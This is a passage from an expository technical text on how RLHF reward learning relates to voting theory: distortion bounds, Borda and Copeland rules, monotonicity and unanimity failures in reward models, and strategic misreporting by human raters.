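If comparisons can't identify the best response, a rule may still guarantee one that is not much worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the guarantee by distortion, a worst-case ratio. They assume that each rater has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to z with probability

σ(η × (u(y) − u(z))).

The number η measures how sharply raters discriminate. Write U(y) for the average of u(y) over all raters. A rule's distortion is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

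highest U of any response / U of the response the rule picks,

with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the rule may deliver only half of the achievable average utility. The results depend on one quantity:

K = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below K for every number of responses. For large η, K is very close to η/2. Borda count's distortion is at most K², which grows like η², and for large η it is at least about η. Gölz and colleagues leave the exact growth rate open.

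| η | Chance of preferring utility 1 to utility 0 | Best possible guarantee, K | Borda count's upper bound, K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as raters become more reliable, since a rater who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is. In an example with η = 10 and a large pool, about 4.8% of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The rest give it 0 and all others 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no rule can identify the special response. A rule that picks at random will almost always miss it, even though its average utility is about five times that of the others.

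The proof for Borda count compares the logistic curve with two straight lines. For utility differences between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at 0, which has slope t = η/4, and above the chord joining its values at 0 and 1, which has slope c = σ(η) − 1/2. The ratio t/c is K. Averaging over raters gives, for any two responses,

c × U(y) − t × U(z) ≤ p(y, z) − 1/2 ≤ t × U(y) − c × U(z).

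Let b be the Borda winner, y* the response with the highest average utility, and M the mean of U over the pool. Averaging over opponents gives

Borda(b) − 1/2 ≤ t × U(b) − c × M

Borda(y*) − 1/2 ≥ c × U(y*) − t × M.

Since b has the higher Borda score, t × U(b) + (t − c) × M ≥ c × U(y*). The winner's score is also at least 1/2, so the first inequality gives M ≤ K × U(b). Substituting this bound for M gives U(y*) ≤ K² × U(b). One factor of K comes from comparing b with the pool, and the other from comparing the pool with y*.

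The guarantee no longer holds when training has to stay close to a starting policy that differs from the pool. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters compare a and b almost entirely with a third response, c, which the starting policy almost never gives. Training is effectively a choice between a and b, but their rewards mostly reflect how often raters prefer each one to c. The loss can then grow exponentially with η.

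In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond to this result with a finer analysis that limits the size of the rewards. They find that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the training responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of this loss by collecting comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train.

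### Majority rules

Majority labels turn reward fitting into Copeland's rule. An and colleagues change the loss function instead. For one comparison, let Δ be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. Their two losses are

soft Copeland: −tanh(κ × (σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2) × Δ²

soft Kemeny: σ(−Δ/τ).

Here τ and κ control how sharply the loss separates a win from a defeat, and λ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the rewards finite. As τ shrinks, the soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 for one in the right order, so its total counts disagreements with the raters, as Kemeny's rule does. Of the five raters' 15 comparisons, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 4 and B, A, C contradicts 5, so A comes first.

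In their exact forms, both rules always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, so A stays first unless someone adds a response that a majority prefers to A. If majority preferences form a cycle, irrelevant responses can still change the result.

The new losses are harder to train on. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as a mistake gets bigger, but the soft Kemeny loss levels off, so a badly misordered pair produces almost no gradient to correct it. An and colleagues' guarantees apply to the minimum of the loss with unlimited data and don't cover whether training reaches it. Their experiments are synthetic.

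Majority rules also ignore how strongly raters prefer one option to another. When the three raters value B at 0.9, choosing A lowers average utility from 0.94 to 0.60. Borda count correctly chooses B in that case, but it still chooses B when they value it at 0.1, which is the wrong choice.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses. On average, raters prefer a response drawn from it to one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time. Such a lottery always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick a response, and each player's payoff is the margin by which raters prefer their response to the other player's.

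The 23 voters described earlier prefer A to B by 1 vote, B to C by 3 and C to A by 7. Their maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, only 1/11. However, a maximal lottery does not always divide probability among groups. In the example with five raters, A beats both rivals and gets all the probability, so the two raters who like A least see only A.

Maximal lotteries achieve the best possible distortion, K. The lottery wins at least half its direct comparisons with y*, so the proof doesn't go through the pool and needs the straight-line bound only once. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the probabilities of the others, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can disturb the lottery, however close they are. If a slight rewording of A narrowly beats A and also beats B and C, all of A's probability moves to the new version.

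Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to whole policies. It replaces the single reward with a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and trains the policy against versions of itself until no other policy's responses would beat its own more than half the time. A penalty keeps the trained policy near the starting policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the guarantee of K still holds with this penalty, for any starting policy and any way of sampling pairs, when the comparison is with policies that stay at least as close to the start. The method doesn't give each response a single score, and training has to find an equilibrium instead of maximising a fixed reward.

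The guarantee covers only the average over everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The Nash lottery raised average utility across the population but lowered it in several groups. Its distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. A policy that took account of group membership reached 1.08. The simulated raters always picked the coffee they had rated higher, which makes K infinite, so even 1.28 is far better than the theory guarantees.

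### Why RLHF often works anyway

RLHF performs well in practice although it fails many of the standard tests for a voting rule. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the practice, described earlier, of collecting only one label per pair. Prompts with only two responses don't fully explain it, because some prompts have more. In an OpenAI project they cite, each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, enough for Borda count and majority rule to disagree.

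If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, though, that prompt has only one voter, and Borda count, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule all produce that person's ranking. Disagreements between people still matter when the reward model scores similar prompts alike, as they do when each pair has one label.

Xiao and colleagues allow different people to label different pairs, which leaves their result with a weakness. When the labels on three responses form a cycle, the responses tie, which violates unanimity because all the recorded labels on any one pair agree. They call RLHF's success on the majority tests "largely incidental", a by-product of tight labelling budgets. A developer who bought five labels per pair and fitted all of them would unintentionally move from Copeland's rule towards Borda count.

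A simpler explanation is that raters agree. When most people want the same thing, such as a correct answer to a factual question, these rules all choose the same response. Students who need the Pell Grant are no better off under either explanation. If the company asks one random customer to label each pair, that customer will have a high income 80% of the time.

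## Can a vote for a response lower its reward?

Gaining support never lowers a response's score under Borda count or approval voting, but it sometimes lowers the reward that a reward model gives the response. The model computes all rewards from shared parameters, so one comparison changes many rewards at once. For the same reason, the model can give a response a higher reward than one that every rater prefers to it.

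### Voting rules with and without the guarantee

Borda count is monotone because a rater who moves a response up past two rivals gives it two more points, takes one point from each of those rivals, and leaves the other totals unchanged. In the five-rater example, A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2. If one of the two raters who put A last moves it to second place, the totals become 7, 7 and 1. If that rater moves A to the top, A wins by 8 points to 6. Approval voting is also monotone because an extra mark adds 1 to a response's total and leaves the other totals unchanged.

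The guarantee also covers the trained model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls a policy monotonic if a response's probability never falls when that response rises in the rankings. If Borda scores serve as rewards, the optimal policy is monotonic, because the response's own reward goes up and no other reward does.

Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first places, is not monotone: ranking a response higher can make it lose. Suppose 17 raters rank responses A, B and C, and two of them then rank A higher than before.

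| Raters | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

Before the change, A and B have six first places each and C has five. C drops out, its five votes pass to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. After the change, A has eight first places, C has five and B has four. Now B drops out, its four votes pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8. The two raters have made A lose by moving it to the top. Under Borda count, the same change increases A's lead over B from 19 points to 18 before it to 21 points to 16 after it, while C stays at 14.

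FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV*, a defence of instant runoff, argues that A loses because B has lost support, which gives A a stronger opponent in the final, and not because of the extra votes for A. The result would be the same if the two raters had not voted at all, and in this example C would still beat A by 9 to 6. That is a fair account of the mechanism, but the two raters still get their least favourite response by ranking A first, when ranking it second would have made it win.

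Training pipelines can have the same defect. A developer might sample many responses to a prompt, ask raters for their favourites, discard the least popular and collect new comparisons among the rest. Votes for one response then affect which others it is compared with later. Discarding by Borda points instead of first places does not help, because the final winner can still depend on which responses remain. A filter that tests each response separately against a fixed standard avoids the problem, since a vote for one response cannot change which of the others are kept.

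### Rewards with a free score for each response

Fitted rewards are also monotone when each response's score can take any value. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) proved in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that, for a broad class of models including Bradley–Terry, maximum-likelihood fitting respects unanimous preferences and satisfies a monotonicity condition, although it does not always follow the majority.

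In the five-rater example, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C. If one of the two raters who put A last moves A above C, A's lead over C in the best fit grows from about 1.24 to about 2.20. A and B now get equal rewards, although no rater changed their mind about those two.

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, compare the process to the flow of heat. A vote for y over z moves heat from z to y. Some of it then spreads to other responses through the comparisons that connect them, but none of them can warm more than y. But free scores don't generalize to new responses. With the usual penalty on large rewards, a response that nobody has compared gets a score of zero, no matter how closely it resembles a popular one.

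### How shared parameters bring the failure back

A reward model has to score new responses, so it uses features that different responses share. Fageot and colleagues show with two features that sharing features is enough to break monotonicity, the rule that a vote for a response never lowers its reward, even when the reward is linear (a weighted sum of the features).

In their example, response y has features (1, 0), z has (2, 0) and a third response, w, has (0, 1). Suppose the first feature counts needless caveats and the second counts factual slips. The model currently subtracts 1 for each caveat and 1.1 for each slip. A rater then prefers y, which has one caveat, to z, which has two. The model can fit this vote better by subtracting more for each caveat, say 1.2. The probabilities below assume equal starting probabilities and an optimisation strength of 1.

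| Response | Reward before | Reward after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y (one caveat) | −1.0 | −1.2 | 44.0% | 41.6% |
| z (two caveats) | −2.0 | −2.4 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| w (one slip) | −1.1 | −1.1 | 39.8% | 45.9% |

The vote for y lowered y's reward and probability, and y lost first place to w, which the rater never saw.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the rater voted for y. If the rater dislikes all caveats, w's reward should rise relative to y's. If the rater thinks one caveat is right and two are too many, the model has penalised y for the quality that won it the vote. The comparison is consistent with both explanations, and the model's features determine which one it fits.

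### Monotonicity in trained language models

The same thing happens in real networks. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025), Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-labelled preferences. They recorded how the scores of the chosen and rejected responses changed at each training step, and found that either score could go up or down. Models without earlier instruction training tended to behave better, but the researchers call that pattern "far from robust". Others had already seen DPO reduce the probability of preferred responses.

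Bareilles and colleagues distinguish several guarantees that a training method might offer when it receives a vote for y over z.

| Kind of monotonicity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pairwise | y's lead over z does not shrink |
| Individual score | y's reward does not fall, and z's does not rise |
| Individual probability | y's probability does not fall, and z's does not rise |
| Fully pairwise | y's lead over every other response does not shrink |

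Each guarantee can be local, covering only very small changes to the data, or global. It can also apply either to the minimum of the loss or to a single training step. Free scores meet the fully pairwise requirement globally, so y's probability does not fall either.

For models with shared parameters, the main theorem establishes only local pairwise monotonicity. Suppose training has reached a strict minimum of the loss, and a developer adds one vote for y over z with a tiny weight ε. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the lead of y over z changes by approximately

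ε × σ(r(z) − r(y)) × gᵀH⁻¹g.

The vector g describes how the lead changes with each parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the kind of strict minimum the theorem assumes, H is positive definite, so whenever g is not zero, gᵀH⁻¹g is positive and the lead grows.

The change in y's own reward has the same form, except that the gradient of r(y) alone replaces the first g. The product then involves two different vectors and can be negative. In the caveat example, a heavier penalty increases y's lead over z but reduces y's reward, so the two vectors point in opposite directions.

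The guarantee therefore allows the rewards of y and z to fall together, as long as z's falls further. The policy becomes more likely to choose y over z, but it may produce both less often and shift towards responses that nobody compared. For linear rewards with a convex loss and a suitable penalty, the pairwise guarantee extends to changes of any size. Large networks are harder to cover because the theorem requires a strict minimum, and they often have many parameter settings with the same loss. The theorem also doesn't cover some alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss. For example, identity preference optimisation (IPO) pulls y's lead over z towards a fixed target, so a new vote for y can shrink a lead that already exceeds the target.

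A single, very small training step on a comparison that favors y over z raises y's score if the squared length of y's gradient exceeds the dot product of y's gradient with z's. The step lowers y's score if the dot product is larger, which can happen when the network represents the two responses similarly and z's gradient is longer. Bareilles and colleagues do not test whether this explains the drops they saw in the Llama models. They give a sufficient condition for a vote for a response not to lower its score at the minimum of the loss, but it concerns a matrix with one row for every possible response. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers consider this kind of monotonicity very unlikely in any language model.

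### Generalising without the failure

Some models can score new responses and still be monotone. Fageot and colleagues prove this for linear rewards when the features form what they call a diffusion embedding. The test for one starts with the matrix of dot products between the responses' feature vectors, adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry, and inverts the result. For every λ, the inverse must have no positive entries off the diagonal and a positive sum in each row. The caveat example fails because the row for z has a negative sum when λ is below 1.

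A vote for a response can't lower its reward if responses are sorted into separate classes and each one gets the score of its class plus its own correction. If one class contains refusals, a vote for a refusal over an answer raises the scores of all refusals, but it raises the chosen one most because its correction goes up too. A new refusal starts with the score of its class. Fageot and colleagues have in mind YouTube videos grouped by channel. In simulations with 20 items in 10 classes, this model needed far fewer comparisons to reach the same accuracy as a model that scores each item separately.

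However, classes can express much less than the features of a language model, and most features do not guarantee monotonicity. When Fageot and colleagues generated random features for up to 15 items, monotonicity was likely only with many features per item. A reward model has thousands of features, but the number of possible responses is unlimited. Giving every response a large enough free score alongside its features restores monotonicity, but the model then generalises less from one response to another.

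### Reversing a unanimous preference

Shared parameters can also break unanimity (Pareto optimality). *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a setting called linear social choice. Each response is a point in a space of features, and each rater prefers responses that lie further along their own direction in that space. The fitted reward must also be linear, so it too ranks responses along a single direction.

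Their counterexample has three main responses, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0), each with a close copy. Suppose two raters have the direction (1, 1), so they rank a first and c last, and one rater has the direction (−1, 0) and ranks them the other way round. The copies of a and b lie 0.01 to the left of the originals, and the copy of c, called c′, is at (−0.01, 0.02). All three raters prefer c′ to c. (The published proof contains a wrong value, which a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) avoids by placing c′ as it is here.)

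The Bradley–Terry fit gives a reward of about 0.94 to a, 0.48 to b, 0 to c and −0.004 to c′, so it ranks c′ below c even though every rater prefers c′. The raters disagree about almost every other pair, and the best compromise on those pairs is a direction close to (1, 0), which gives c′ a lower reward than c. Turning the direction far enough to rank c′ above c would improve the fit on that one pair of near-identical responses but worsen it on many others.

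A gap of 0.004 would hardly affect training, but the same direction also scores responses that are further apart. All three raters would prefer a response at (−1, 2) to c, yet its reward is about −0.41. At an optimisation strength of 10, training would make that response about 60 times less likely than c if both started out equally likely.

Ge and colleagues show that every loss in a broad convex family, including Bradley–Terry, can fail in this way. These losses can also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some linear reward can. Both failures occur even when every rater ranks all the responses and every pair is compared equally often.

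Fitting rewards to majority labels gives Copeland's rule when scores are free, but it does not guarantee unanimity when rewards must be linear. Ge and colleagues prove that, under this constraint, any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can reverse a unanimous preference. A linear reward sometimes has to contradict some of the majorities, and the labels do not show which of them are unanimous.

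Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking from the top down. The ranking must be one that a linear reward can produce, and it must agree with every unanimous preference. First place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score (the most majority wins) among those that can come first in such a ranking. Second place is filled in the same way, and so on.

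This rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It is also monotone for the winner, meaning that the top response stays on top if it rises on someone's ballot. This holds because the change can only improve the response's Copeland score relative to its rivals, and any new unanimous preference must be in its favour. Responses lower down have no such guarantee. The rule also requires each rater's ranking to be linear. To apply it, a developer must know which preferences are unanimous and what the majority prefers on each pair, but could estimate both from samples.

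The survey compared the Copeland-based rule with Bradley–Terry fitting in a simulation of the six-response example, using 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair and thirty random seeds. The rule's ranking matched the unanimous preference every time. But with enough data, the top-ranked response was equally bad for the minority under both methods. The rule had corrected the order near the bottom of the ranking, which made no difference to the raters who disliked the winner.

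### More flexible rewards and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a fixed amount of flexibility in the reward function is not enough to solve this problem. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, because a few principles will agree on a pair of responses far more often than a large group of people will.

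An example with one rater explains the failure. The rater has the direction (0.5, 1) and judges a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.01, 0.01), preferring a to c and c to b. If the reward's direction must have length 1, the best fit is very close to (1, 0). This separates a from the other two as widely as possible, but it gives c a reward of about −0.01 and b a reward of 0, which reverses the rater's preference between them. Because the length is limited, the fit favours the comparisons with the largest differences. With several raters, disagreements have a similar effect even without an explicit limit, because they penalise large rewards in either direction.

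Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. In their example, two raters outvote a third on every pair except one, on which all three agree. They place enough other responses around that pair that only one polynomial best fits the disputed comparisons, and it gives the response all three raters prefer a lower reward than the other response in the pair. The example uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2.

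They also show that better data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. The difference between the two responses in a comparison has a direction and a length in the feature space. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two raters differ, the fitted reward matches every unanimous preference, including those about responses nobody compared.

The proof relies on the symmetry of the data, which means that for a reward vector of fixed length, each rater's share of the loss depends only on the angle between that vector and the rater's own. If the reward ranked some pair of responses against every rater's preference, turning its vector towards the unanimous preference would reduce its angle to every rater's vector. That would lower the total loss, so the original reward could not have been the best fit.

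Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions is harder and may require new comparisons. Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give a case in which the directions are evenly spread but unequal lengths still lead to a violation. Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, though they doubt that it is desirable there. When two groups have opposing directions, majority consistency would make the reward jump from one group's direction to the other's as soon as the other group became the majority.

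### Paying for the guarantees with slack

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far the rewards must depart from linearity. They add an individual adjustment, called slack, to each response's linear reward. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack that satisfies all unanimous preferences and the majority preferences that remain after some are removed to break any cycles. Unlike the Copeland-based rule, this works even if the raters' rankings are not linear.

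A new response has no slack, so only the linear part can score it. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by a set margin, in exchange for more slack. Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation, in which each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 groups and represented the statements by 768 features from a fixed text-embedding model. The table shows the share of preferences that the linear part reversed.

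| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in violations, which is the percentage-point drop from 17.51% to 1.39%. The relative reduction was 92%. Most of the violations were of majority preferences, which the Bradley–Terry loss is not designed to follow, since it reproduces Borda count when scores are unconstrained. Unanimous preferences are a fairer test, and their violation rate fell from 2.24% to 0.44%. The researchers measured violations on the preferences they had used for fitting, so the results do not show how well the method would rank new statements.

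### Large networks that learn their own features

The proofs about unanimity assume fixed features, but developers usually train a reward model's whole network, including the features. A network flexible enough to give each training response any score can reach the Borda order, which respects every unanimous preference in the data. The counterexamples use more responses than the reward function can fit freely. For a hidden layer of width 100, Hollender and Kraiczy's construction uses about 1.5 million carefully placed responses. They conjecture that deep networks and transformers of any fixed size can also fail. Even if they are right, ordinary preference data may look nothing like the datasets that cause the failure.

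However, richer features cannot remove the raters' disagreements. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses that raters judge differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single set of rewards can reproduce, such as cycles.

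In the example, two-thirds of raters prefer the first of three responses to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. If the feature has the same value for the first and third responses, the preferences average out to a tie on every pair, and the avoidable loss is about 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the best fit still gives them equal rewards, and the avoidable loss is the same size, but all of it is agreement cost.

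Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data and in people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Richer features can reproduce any reward based on coarser ones if they preserve every distinction the coarser ones made. The best possible fit then gets no worse, so a higher total must come from how the reward was fitted. A larger network can therefore correct reversals caused by crude features, but training it still requires a way to settle real conflicts between raters.

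For large networks, the Llama experiment is the most direct evidence that a vote can backfire, because it updated real language models on ordinary preference data. However, it tracked how scores changed from one step to the next, not whether the finished models gave preferred responses less often. The 2.24% rate of reversed unanimous preferences comes from a linear reward on fixed features, and a fully trained network could reverse more or fewer. Developers could test their own reward models by setting aside pairs on which several raters all agree and counting how many the model reverses. They cannot identify such pairs if they buy only one label per pair.

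## How can raters gain by misreporting under Borda count?

Under Borda count, ranking a response higher never hurts it, but a rater can often help a favourite more by lying about its rivals. Usually the rater ranks the favourite's strongest rival below responses they like less, which voting theorists call burying. Standard reward training ranks responses in Borda order under ideal conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the people who label its data may therefore have a reason to misreport.

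### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Switching to another voting rule does not remove the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a separate proof of 1975, showed that every reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options gives some voter a reason to lie in some situation. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the theorem for rules that return a single winner from at least three options, make no use of chance and accept any ranking from any voter. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

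- It is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's first choice always wins.
- It is imposing, meaning that some option loses whatever the ballots.
- It is manipulable, meaning that for some set of ballots a voter can get a better outcome by misreporting.

Borda count with a fixed tie-breaking rule has no dictator and lets any response win. With three or more responses, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore implies that some rater can gain by misreporting for at least one set of ballots. The theorem doesn't establish how common such ballots are or how much the rater gains.

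Strategyproof rules do exist under narrower conditions. With two responses, majority vote is strategyproof, because a vote for the response a rater likes less can only help that response. Strategyproof rules also exist when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the responses lie along a line and every rater likes them less the further they are from the rater's favourite in either direction. The five raters, three of whom rank the responses A, B, C and two of whom rank them B, C, A, fit this pattern if the line runs A, B, C. Conitzer and Walsh explain that with an odd number of raters, choosing the median rater's favourite is then strategyproof, and here it would select A.

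Developers can't count on raters' preferences being single-peaked. Teplova and Ianovski remark in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* that no real-world set of preferences actually is. A developer could reject every ballot that breaks the pattern, but Conitzer and Walsh object that this just forces raters whose preferences don't fit to misreport them.

Asking raters for scores or pairwise labels instead of rankings doesn't help either. Gibbard derived the theorem from a broader result about any procedure in which people's actions together determine the outcome. Apart from trivial cases, no such procedure without chance can guarantee every participant an action that is best whatever the others do.

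A trained policy uses chance, since it gives each response a probability instead of picking one winner. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the analysis to voting rules that use chance. Gibbard found that only a narrow class of lotteries over simpler rules is strategyproof. He also pointed out that a voter's incentives then depend on more than a ranking, because someone choosing between lotteries has to consider how much better one option is than another. The same is true of a rater trying to influence a policy.

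### Burying B

The three raters who like A best can't give it more points, because they already rank it first. But they can take points from B by reporting the ranking A, C, B.

| A-raters who bury B | A | B | C | Share of raters recorded as preferring B to C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1.0 | B |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.8 | A and B tie |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | A |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | A |

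In pairwise labels, a rater who buries B answers truthfully about A against B and A against C, and lies only by marking B as losing to C. When two raters do this, B's fitted Bradley–Terry reward falls from 0.31 to −0.27 and C's rises from −1.24 to −0.54, while A's stays at 0. A moves from second to first, although no label involving A has changed.

The two raters who like B best already rank B first and A last, so they can stop A from winning only by helping C win instead. If all three A-raters bury B and the other two respond by reporting C, B, A, C wins with 7 points to A's 6, even though all five raters prefer B to C.

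Burying here elects the response that a majority prefers to each rival, but it lowers average utility if the three A-raters like B almost as much as A, as in the earlier example where they value B at 0.9. Burying can also defeat a majority's favourite. In an example from lecture slides by Nisarg Shah, two voters rank four options b, a, c, d and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. Honest ballots give b 8 points and a 7. If the third voter reports a, c, d, b instead, b drops to 6 and a wins, even though two of the three voters rank b first. The slides quote Borda's reply to critics who raised this problem: "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

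Misreporting does further harm in reward training because a reward model learns from every label, whereas the losers' ranking no longer matters once an election is over. The two false labels raised C from 1.24 below A to 0.54 below it. If the raters dislike C because it contains a factual error, and the model scores similar responses alike, the false labels will also make the model penalize factual errors less on other prompts.

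### How many raters it takes

With m responses, a ballot that ranks the leader second gives it m − 2 wins out of a possible m − 1. Moving it to last place takes all of those wins away. If a share s of the raters do this, the leader's average win rate falls by

s(m − 2)/(m − 1).

Their favourite was already first on those ballots, so its win rate stays the same. It overtakes the leader if the fall is larger than the leader's margin, d, which requires

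s > d(m − 1)/(m − 2).

In the example, B leads A by 0.7 to 0.6, so d is 0.1. With three responses, the required share is more than 20%, so two of the five raters are enough. The next table gives the threshold for the same margin and larger pools of responses.

| Responses | Share of raters needed to overturn a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible |
| 3 | More than 20% |
| 4 | More than 15% |
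| 5 | More than 13.3% |
| 9 | More than 11.4% |

A larger pool makes burying more effective because there are more responses to put above the leader. It also makes burying less risky because each of those responses gains less. If a share s of raters bury the leader in a pool of m responses, each of the m − 2 responses other than the leader and those raters' favorite moves up one place on their ballots and gains s/(m − 1). With three responses and 40% of raters burying, C gains 20 percentage points. With nine responses and 11.4% burying, each of the seven others gains about 1.4 points, so none is likely to win by accident.

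The formula is for buriers who honestly rank the leader second. Raters who honestly rank it lower can take fewer points from it, and those who already rank it last can't take any. Burying therefore works best for raters who quite like the leader but slightly prefer another option.

Under Borda count, one rater in a large group can do little by misreporting. With 1,000 raters and nine responses, one rater who buries the leader lowers its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Individual raters can have much more influence under other methods. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method designed for raters with diverse preferences, one strategic rater can in the worst case reduce the trained policy's welfare from near the maximum to near zero.

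### Optimisation strength

A rater who buries B increases the chance of getting A, but also the chance of getting C. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strongly training optimises the reward. Suppose the two buriers value A at 1, B at u and C at 0, where u lies between 0 and 1. Their expected utility is the probability of A plus u times the probability of B, so burying pays if

rise in the probability of A > u × fall in the probability of B.

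The next table applies the formula for the optimal policy to the fitted rewards, with equal starting probabilities.

| β | Chances of A, B, C with honest labels | Chances after two raters bury B | Burying pays if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38, 0.51, 0.11 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.34, 0.63, 0.03 | 0.52, 0.30, 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.18, 0.82, 0.00 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.00 | 0.93, 0.06, 0.00 | 0.995 |

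At an optimisation strength of 1, burying B lowers its probability by about 0.19 but raises A's by only 0.05. The rest goes to C, the lying raters' least favourite, so the lie benefits only those who dislike B nearly as much as C. At a strength of 5, most of B's loss goes to A, and the lie benefits almost anyone who prefers A. Below a strength of about 0.2, burying B makes A slightly less likely, because C's reward rises by more than B's falls. Weak optimisation therefore reduces the incentive to bury B, but it also makes the model follow honest preferences less closely.

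That discouragement can disappear if the starting policy rarely produces the response that raters bury a rival under. If the model originally produces C only 1% of the time and A and B equally often otherwise, burying at a strength of 1 benefits the rater for values of u up to about 0.97. C's reward rises as much as before, but the model still almost never produces it. This assumes that raters compare all three pairs equally often even though C is rare.

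In training, a single false label can shift the policy's probabilities without changing which response comes first, whereas a ballot in an election matters only if it changes the winner. If one A-rater buries B, Borda count gives a tie, but the policy still moves in that rater's favour whenever u is below about 0.33 at a strength of 1. A second A-rater who buries B adds less, and this second false label helps only if u is below about 0.17. The more raters are already burying B, the more of its lost probability goes to C.

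### When everyone buries

Burying is most dangerous when several groups try it at once. Suppose three raters honestly rank four responses A > B > C > D, B > C > A > D, and C > A > B > D, so all of them put D last. Each can bury their favourite's rivals by moving D up to second place, which changes the ballots to A > D > B > C, B > D > C > A, and C > D > A > B. If all three do this, D wins with 6 points to 4 for each other response, counting 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last.

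| Who buries | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | A, B and C tie |
| The rater who likes A best | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | A |
| The raters who like A and B best | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | A and B tie |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | D |

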